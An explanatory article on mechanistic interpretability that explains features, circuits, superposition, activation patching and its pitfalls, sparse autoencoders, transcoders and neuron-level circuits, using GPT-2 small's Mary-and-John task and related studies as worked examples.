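# Attributing a model's behaviour to separate mechanisms: features, circuits and the experiments that isolate them

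## Features, circuits and causes inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts how it continues. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but not the capabilities it produces. Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to work out why it gave a particular answer. Much of this work is attribution, which means finding which parts of the network produced a behaviour and how much each part contributed. Attribution is difficult largely because one answer can have several sources within the network.

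In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". In this task, which they call indirect object identification, the opening clause introduces two people, the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This result shows that the model can do the task, but not how it does it. A network could answer "Mary" here by repeating the first name in the sentence, by picking the name that occurs only once, or by some combination of the two.

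### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries the token's position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers read from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

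Each layer has two stages. In the first, a set of attention heads moves information between positions. A head computes a "value" vector v from the residual stream at every position, then forms a weighted sum for each position i,

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

where the weight A_ij fixes how much position i takes from position j, which is either the same position or an earlier one. The head multiplies r_i by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each source position. Where a head takes information from is therefore a separate matter from what it takes, and Elhage and colleagues analyse the two separately.

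The second stage is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, which the layer multiplies by the activation and adds to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

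After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

A transformer with no layers could only predict the next token from the current one. The best it could learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. At the end of the Mary and John sentence, it would have only the word "to", which gives it no basis for choosing between the names. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so they must carry information about the names to that last position.

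GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total. Every head and every MLP layer adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector is a sum with one term per component. Measuring how far each term favours "Mary" is not enough to attribute the answer, because the terms depend on one another. A head in the ninth layer computes its output from a stream that already holds everything the first eight layers added. A component can therefore add almost nothing to the answer directly and still determine it by changing what a later component does.

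### Features and circuits

This piece-by-piece approach to studying networks grew out of work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims in *Zoom In* that they labelled speculative, drawing most of their examples from an image classifier named InceptionV1. They proposed that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim at the time.

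A feature is a property of the input or of the coming output that the model represents. The best-documented example from Olah and colleagues is the curve detector. One early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to its own orientation. The evidence goes beyond finding pictures with curves that make these neurons fire. When the researchers optimised images to make a neuron fire, they got curves. When they rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded as the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also set weights by hand to implement curve detection, and the result behaved much like the original neurons.

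Although each feature here has its own neuron, a feature is generally a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A layer that represents several features at once holds the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any subspace of a model's representations and treats its meaning as something still to be shown.

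A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that produces a given behaviour. In InceptionV1, a car-detecting neuron takes input from features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and features for wheels in the lower part. Those features, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit. In language models the nodes are often coarser. Wang and colleagues, for example, build their circuits from whole attention heads at particular token positions. The circuits reported in two papers can therefore differ considerably in their level of detail.

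Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers in 2021, starting with toy models of at most two layers. They left out MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success understanding them. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

MLP layers were hard to analyse in large part because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make circuits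 much harder to trace, because if two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. On this account, the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. In the layer after InceptionV1's car detector, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and no neuron is for cars alone. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can usually still distinguish them.

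Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to inspect. They trained it to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it stored more than two and tolerated some interference. A simple calculation suggests why rarity matters. If five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, turning on one feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two features. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are turned on together, the same steps reduce both their readings to zero and leave the absent feature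 between them at 0.31.

Researchers disagree about whether large language models store their features in this way. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average prediction error (in the logarithmic measure used in training) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two features, the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

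### Cause and correlation

Attributing an answer to a component is a causal claim. In the sense used here, A causes B if setting A to a different value changes B. James Woodward sets out this interventionist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. The change to A must override whatever normally determines A, be uncorrelated with B's other causes, and affect B only through A. A drug trial without a placebo fails the last condition, because being given a pill can speed recovery even when the drug does nothing.

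The standard example is a barometer, whose reading X is correlated with storms Y because air pressure drives both. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, so P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y). Moving the needle by hand does not change the chance of a storm, so P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y), where do(X = x) means that someone set X to x rather than just observing it.

Recordings of a language model running undisturbed can mislead in the same way. Let X be the output of an early head, Y the output of a later head and Z the logit for "Mary", each reduced to a single number, and suppose for simplicity that all the relations are linear. In one account the later head matters:

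Y = aX + U  
Z = bX + cY + V

U and V stand for contributions from the rest of the network. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V.

This last equation leaves out the later head if it is read as a causal account in its own right. Woodward's encyclopedia entry uses this pair of systems to show that two causal structures can agree on every correlation among the measured variables and differ only in what happens when somebody sets Y. Raising Y by one unit raises Z by c on the first account and leaves Z unchanged on the second.

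A researcher studying a network has advantages that a meteorologist lacks. All the weights are available, and the order of the layers rules out some causes, since nothing in the ninth layer can affect the third while the model processes a given token. The researcher can also pause the computation, overwrite one activation and let the rest run on. This meets the surgical conditions with little extra effort, because the new value comes from outside and can reach the output only through the activation it replaced.

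There is good reason to trust interventions, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls the "gold standard" for locating what is responsible for a behaviour, but they support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer carries information correlated with refusal, perhaps only because an earlier layer influences both. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. This does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that they would have the same effect on a new kind of attack. Claiming that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it obeyed requires still stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues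 complain that papers regularly present correlational evidence as if it supported causal or counterfactual claims.

When causes combine nonlinearly, as they do in neural networks, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. An effect measured in a language model is therefore conditional on the prompt and the state of all the other components.

### The order of work

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do and validating the descriptions, returning to the earlier steps whenever validation fails. Attributing a behaviour to mechanisms follows roughly the same course. The researcher first defines the behaviour precisely enough to measure it, then chooses whether to attribute it to heads, neurons or features. The next step is to study the weights and the undisturbed activations, which includes tracing a single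 answer from feature to feature. The researcher then intervenes on one part at a time, and afterwards on combinations that can separate parts which replace or depend on one another. The researcher has enough evidence to assemble a circuit only after these interventions, and then scores it against the full model and asks whether a different explanation would have scored as well.

Researchers read a model's internals before intervening on them mostly because reading takes little compute. Testing the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 experiments per prompt, but testing every pair takes 10,296 and every group of three takes 487,344, so in any larger model researchers need some idea of which parts to test.

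## Stating the behaviour to be explained

The statement "GPT-2 small answers 'Mary'" describes a behaviour too loosely for a researcher to attribute it to particular parts of the network. The researcher first has to choose a number that measures the answer, a set of prompts to measure it on and, usually, an altered version of each prompt on which the behaviour changes. These choices determine much of the result, because the researcher can find only components that affect the chosen number and respond to the chosen alteration.

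### Measuring the answer

For the Mary and John prompt, the usual measure is the logit difference:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" equals the natural logarithm of P(Mary)/P(John). Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over their generated sentences. On a prompt with that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the other tokens in the vocabulary also receive some probability.

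A head that raises the logits of all names equally increases P(Mary) but leaves the logit difference unchanged. It belongs in the explanation if the behaviour is producing "Mary", but not if the behaviour is choosing Mary over John. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer the logit difference. One reason is that the final residual stream is a sum, so each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the others do. A component's effect on probability, however, depends on the starting probability. Raising a token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by 7.4, which can take its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 27% to 73%.

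The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the logit for "John" falls as well as when the logit for "Mary" rises. If the altered prompt makes the model assign a high probability to the wrong name, an intervention that merely damages the model will flatten its output, which raises the logit difference and looks like an improvement. It helps to check the two logits separately.

Accuracy, meaning whether "Mary" comes first, suits a final test better than a search. A component can contribute a lot without changing the top answer, while another gets all the credit for a small last push. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution P with the undisturbed one:

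D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ_t P_clean(t) log [P_clean(t) / P(t)]

where t runs over every token. It is a sensible choice for explaining the entire prediction, but it also picks up many changes that have nothing to do with names. Computing several measures costs little compared with running the model, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing so.

### Choosing the contrast

Many experiments pair a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, on which the behaviour changes. The researcher copies an activation from one run into the other, a procedure called patching, and measures how much the output changes. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, copying it has no effect. If the next word should be a name in both prompts, the experiment will therefore tend to miss the components that establish this.

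The clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has several possible partners:

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name appears twice, and where it first appears | One name appears twice |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name appears twice | One name appears twice, and it is the second of the pair |
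| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | All the names, and no name appears twice | The grammar |

GPT-2 small has heads that detect repetition. Some of them, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first and write its position into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information on to the name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and so turn them away from "John". The first two rows of the table still contain a repetition, but the three-name prompt removes it and leaves these heads nothing to detect. Wang and colleagues ablated components by replacing their outputs with an average over three-name sentences, because an average over ordinary ones would have preserved the information that a name appears twice.

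Even when the contrasting sentences also repeat a name, the choice of contrast can hide the heads that detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences. When the repeated name first appeared in a different position in the other sentence, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When only the name was different, the logit difference fell less than 8% as far. A researcher who relied on the second contrast could conclude that these heads play no part in the task.

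The three-name contrast changes so much at once that it cannot show which property a component tracks. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow contrasts to explore and a wide one to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

### Localisations that changed with the method

In 2023 researchers had no common practice for choosing corruptions and measures. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated several analyses with different choices of each. In one, GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Kevin Meng and colleagues had corrupted such prompts by adding random Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and had traced the recall to the early and middle MLP layers. Using noise, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and found a clear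 peak in the effect around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with another one, such as the Colosseum, using 145 pairs of prompts, the peak was no longer distinct. On addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave a sharper result than adding noise.

The choice of output measure also affected the results. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. Under token replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

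They suspected that noise puts the model into states unlike any it met in training, and results on the Mary and John task gave this some support. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give the recipient 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made these heads attend to the other name and otherwise behave normally. Adding noise to that token instead split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the full logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. They called this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to follow their advice and replace tokens where a suitable substitute exists.

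The experimenter must also choose which tokens to replace. Replacing the second "John" revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Replacing both names in the opening clause with unrelated names, and measuring the effect by logit difference, revealed all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. After the second "John" was changed to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which meant −0.027 on the negative side. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, although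 using the logit difference detected both.

### Prompt sets that pool several mechanisms

A prompt set can make a behaviour look broader than it is. In Wang and colleagues' templates, the recipient is always the name that appears once, so "names the recipient" and "names the unrepeated person" fit the same answers. To separate the two descriptions, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John, the name already repeated, caused no comparable drop in performance. The narrower description, "names the unrepeated person", is closer to what their circuit explains.

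The model may also handle some prompts in a set differently from others. Automated searches for circuits typically score each connection between components on every prompt and then average the scores. A connection that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest gets the same average as one that scores 0.5 on every prompt, so the average can't show whether the model uses one mechanism for the whole set or two mechanisms for different prompts.

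Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one box. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits containing 5% of its connections and scored each circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything.

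| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are in only the addition circuit, 55% are in only the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit is largely two overlapping circuits, which measuring its faithfulness would not reveal.

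A single task label may cover several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and checked 136 pairs of variants across three models to see whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on the other. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. The seven pairs without transfer are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms, because one-way transfer could also mean that one variant uses everything the other does and something more. Even in the one-way pairs, faithfulness could drop sharply in the direction that failed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

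Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the prompts first and then run an existing circuit search on each group. In their test, they recorded which connections carried 99% of the importance on each prompt, compressed each record to 20 numbers and clustered the results. A GPT-2 prompt set that mixed two tasks split into seven groups, each containing only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, at least 87% of prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, against 50% by chance, though the researchers had supplied the number of groups. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. On the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right because two tasks produced seven groups.

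Pooling also affects the Mary and John task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the recipient came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they depended on the wording instead. One name mover head in GPT-2 small worked in both clusters but received different inputs in each. When the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked that name with a signal that an automated procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. The labels come from another language model and are only suggestive, but a list of components alone would not have shown the difference.

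Grouping prompts does not help when several abilities contribute to the answer on a single prompt. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits found on natural text include skills unrelated to the one being studied. They looked at induction, the skill of continuing "A B … A" with "B". In "Generate a question with a", the model may predict "question" by repeating the earlier phrase, but the rest of the context and the last word alone also influence the prediction. They made two corrupted versions of each prompt, one to capture each of these other influences, and kept only the chains of components that appeared with the original prompt but with neither corrupted version.

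In GPT-2 small, this filter increased the overlap between the induction circuit and a simpler skill, copying information from the previous token. The share of the induction circuit's connections that also belonged to the simpler skill rose from 19% to 74%. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because induction is supposed to build on that skill, but this reasoning comes close to assuming the conclusion. The amount of contamination is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the work, *Skill Path* (2024), only about 10% to 20% of the strong paths in the corrupted texts belonged to none of the skills studied.

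### Signs of a badly stated behaviour

Effects that vary widely from prompt to prompt are a warning. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts of the Mary and John type. They used exact interventions, so approximation error could not explain the large variation they found. They define the score of a connection e as

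S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one, M_e the connection's activation and Y the output measure. Since x′ is part of the definition, a new prompt pair can change a component's score and its rank. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on many resampled versions of the prompt set and reporting how well the circuits agree.

If the variation follows the wording of the prompts, the behaviour probably needs a narrower statement. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. The circuits they found for individual prompts fell into two groups, according to the prompt's template, and the two groups had almost no connections in common. They infer that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because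 the number of possible templates is unlimited. A researcher can still explain the behaviour on one family of templates and limit the claim to that family.

An extreme score on a single prompt can also come from a small denominator, because faithfulness divides by the change that the contrast produces in the full model. If a circuit misses that change by 0.1, its score is off by 5% when the full change is 2 but by 200% when it is 0.05. Wu and colleagues argue that very poor scores on individual prompts often arise this way. Prompts on which the contrast barely changes the output hardly show the behaviour, so it is better to find them before the analysis starts.

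Another warning sign is a circuit that matters just as much for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and compared the damage from removing a task's own heads and MLP layers with the damage from removing those identified for other tasks. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one search method and 5.4 with another. Such a result may mean that the contrast did not separate the task from general language processing. It may also mean that whole heads and layers are too coarse as units, since circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks.

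## Choosing the parts to attribute it to

After stating the behaviour, the researcher has to decide what counts as a part of the model. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but its MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons, and a second network can describe those neurons' activations using an even larger number of learned features. The researcher can attribute the behaviour only to the parts chosen at this stage. If one of those parts combines two mechanisms, or one mechanism is split across several parts, later experiments on them may never reveal the mistake.

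| Unit | Extra training needed | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | None | Separate mechanisms inside one head or layer |
| Neurons | None | Features that many neurons share |
| Learned features | A second network for each place studied | Anything the second network fails to reproduce |
| Components of the weights | A costly search over the model's own weights | Mechanisms that the search merges or splits |

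Heads and MLP layers are the easiest units to use, and their outputs add up exactly to the final residual stream. But effects inside them can cancel. If one neuron in an MLP layer adds 2.0 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1.9, the layer as a whole adds 0.1, and a researcher who measures only layers will probably ignore it. A head can also do more than one job. The name mover head that Franco and colleagues found in two clusters of prompts responds to different signals in each cluster, but it appears as a single part in a list of heads.

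Splitting layers into neurons removes the first problem, but polysemantic neurons made many researchers doubt that neurons were the right parts. From 2023, much of the field turned to learned features instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the original vector x:

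f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here f has one entry per feature, usually many more than x has, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. In the standard version, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_dec have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the columns.

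Consider a layer with two neurons and an SAE with three features, whose directions are d₁ = (0.8, 0.6), d₂ = (0.6, −0.8) and d₃ = (−1, 0). Suppose d₁ represents French text, d₂ represents legal language, and the model is reading a French contract, which produces the activations x = (2.2, 0.4). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and the offsets are zero, then

f₁ = 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.0  
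f₂ = 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.0  
f₃ = ReLU(−2.2) = 0

The decoder returns 2.0 d₁ + 1.0 d₂ = (2.2, 0.4), exactly x. Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither has a clean meaning, but the SAE separates the activation into "French" at strength 2 and "legal" at strength 1. The two directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere with each other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that orthogonal features not aligned with the neurons are enough to make neurons polysemantic.

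The same example shows how the training objective affects the activities. With λ = 0.2, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Setting every entry of b_enc to −0.1 reduces the activities to 1.9 and 0.9, and the loss becomes 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.58. The SAE therefore has a lower loss when its activities understate the strength of both features, an effect known as shrinkage. Later designs reduce shrinkage, for example by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the most active features.

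A single feature pointing along x would reduce the loss further, to 0.45, with an activity of about 2.24 (the length of x) and no reconstruction error. Whether the SAE learns "French" and "legal" or one feature for "French legal text" therefore depends on how often the two occur together in the training data and how many features the dictionary has room for. The loss does not depend on how the model uses the activation.

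An SAE's reconstruction x̂ also usually differs from the original activation x. Researchers who trace a circuit through SAE features often add the difference x − x̂ back as an "error" term so that the model runs as before. This term can carry part of the behaviour, but it has no interpretation.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, but it takes an MLP layer's input and has to produce the layer's output:

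L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i, with ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

An SAE describes the activations at one place. SAEs before and after an MLP layer show which features go in and which come out, but the layer's neurons lie in between, and the effect of one incoming feature depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces the layer itself. Each of its features reads from the residual stream along one fixed direction and writes to it along another. If feature i in an early layer has activation f_i and writes along d_i, and feature j in a later layer reads along e_j, the direct contribution of i to j is f_i (e_j · d_i), apart from the rescaling that the model applies before each layer. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

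Transcoders are attractive for circuit analysis because they separate the fixed connections between features from the features' activity on a given prompt. Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea with features that write to several later layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared transcoders and sparse autoencoders on the same models and found the transcoders' features easier to interpret. However, a transcoder only has to match the layer's output on the training data, and it may compute that output differently from the layer's own neurons. A connection between two transcoder features is therefore a hypothesis about the original model.

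### Learned features are not a unique set of atoms

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find a canonical set of features, meaning one complete list of units that do not break down further. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Some features closely resembled ones the smaller SAE already had, and could replace them. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed.

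Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE and found that many of the large SAE's features were combinations of features like those in a smaller one. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Since small SAEs leave features out and large ones contain compounds, there is no obvious size at which the list of features is both complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for atomic features by other means or choose a size that suits the task.

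The larger dictionary's compounds are related to feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature in a small SAE for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into three, including one for the letters and one for the digits. If a circuit contains one base64 feature at one dictionary size and three at another, the difference comes more from the SAE than from the model.

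Absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word and found an apparent "starts with S" feature that failed to fire on some S words, such as "short". The feature for the word "short" represented its first letter instead. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, and the word "short" activates both at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. One feature that combines the directions rebuilds the same vector at strength 1.41 and incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ. A researcher who ablates "starts with S" on a prompt containing "short" will see no effect, and may wrongly conclude that the first letter plays no part in the answer.

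Since researchers have no list of true features to check an SAE against, they often score it by how well it reconstructs activations and how well a language model can describe its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to SAEs for Pythia models of many sizes and for versions of the same models with random weights, and found similar scores in many settings. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the tokens it reads, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one word and a language model can label it correctly. Such a feature reflects the text rather than a learned mechanism. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

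*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of the SAE itself at random values, and the resulting SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. SAEs also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in a model, as *Methodological disaster zone* notes.

These results weaken the claim that an SAE's dictionary is the set of features the model itself uses. A feature can still be useful for a particular attribution, but a readable label and a good reconstruction are poor evidence that it is. The researcher has to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes too.

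### The return to neurons

While SAEs were under criticism, several groups went back to neurons. Most recent language models use gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the layer's input, g and u are the neuron's two weight vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The activation h can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

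Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons' contributions. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives a reason to expect meaning to correspond to neurons, but there is no similar reason for the output entries. The researchers, at the research lab Transluce, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They picked the highest-scoring parts on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the resulting circuits on 40 others.

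Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. They still fell short of circuits made of SAE features, but the gap closed when the researchers replaced integrated gradients, a common way of estimating each part's effect, with RelP. RelP treats attention patterns and other nonlinear factors as constants. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Unlike SAE features, the neurons needed no second network and left no error term.

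Agreement is a simple behaviour with a clear grammatical contrast, so Arora and colleagues also tested a two-step question, which asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the earlier study. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model rank the state above the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

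That single-neuron result is strong evidence that at least some neurons have a consistent role. The six groups are weaker evidence, because the researchers picked them by hand from fewer than a tenth of the neurons, and scaling the "state" group did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, made a much broader claim in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the evidence that pushed it away from neurons, including evidence from *Zoom In*, which he had co-written with Olah and colleagues. One example was the car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing a car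 feature there for later use. He also says that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Olah and colleagues had looked for such a shared property and ruled it out.

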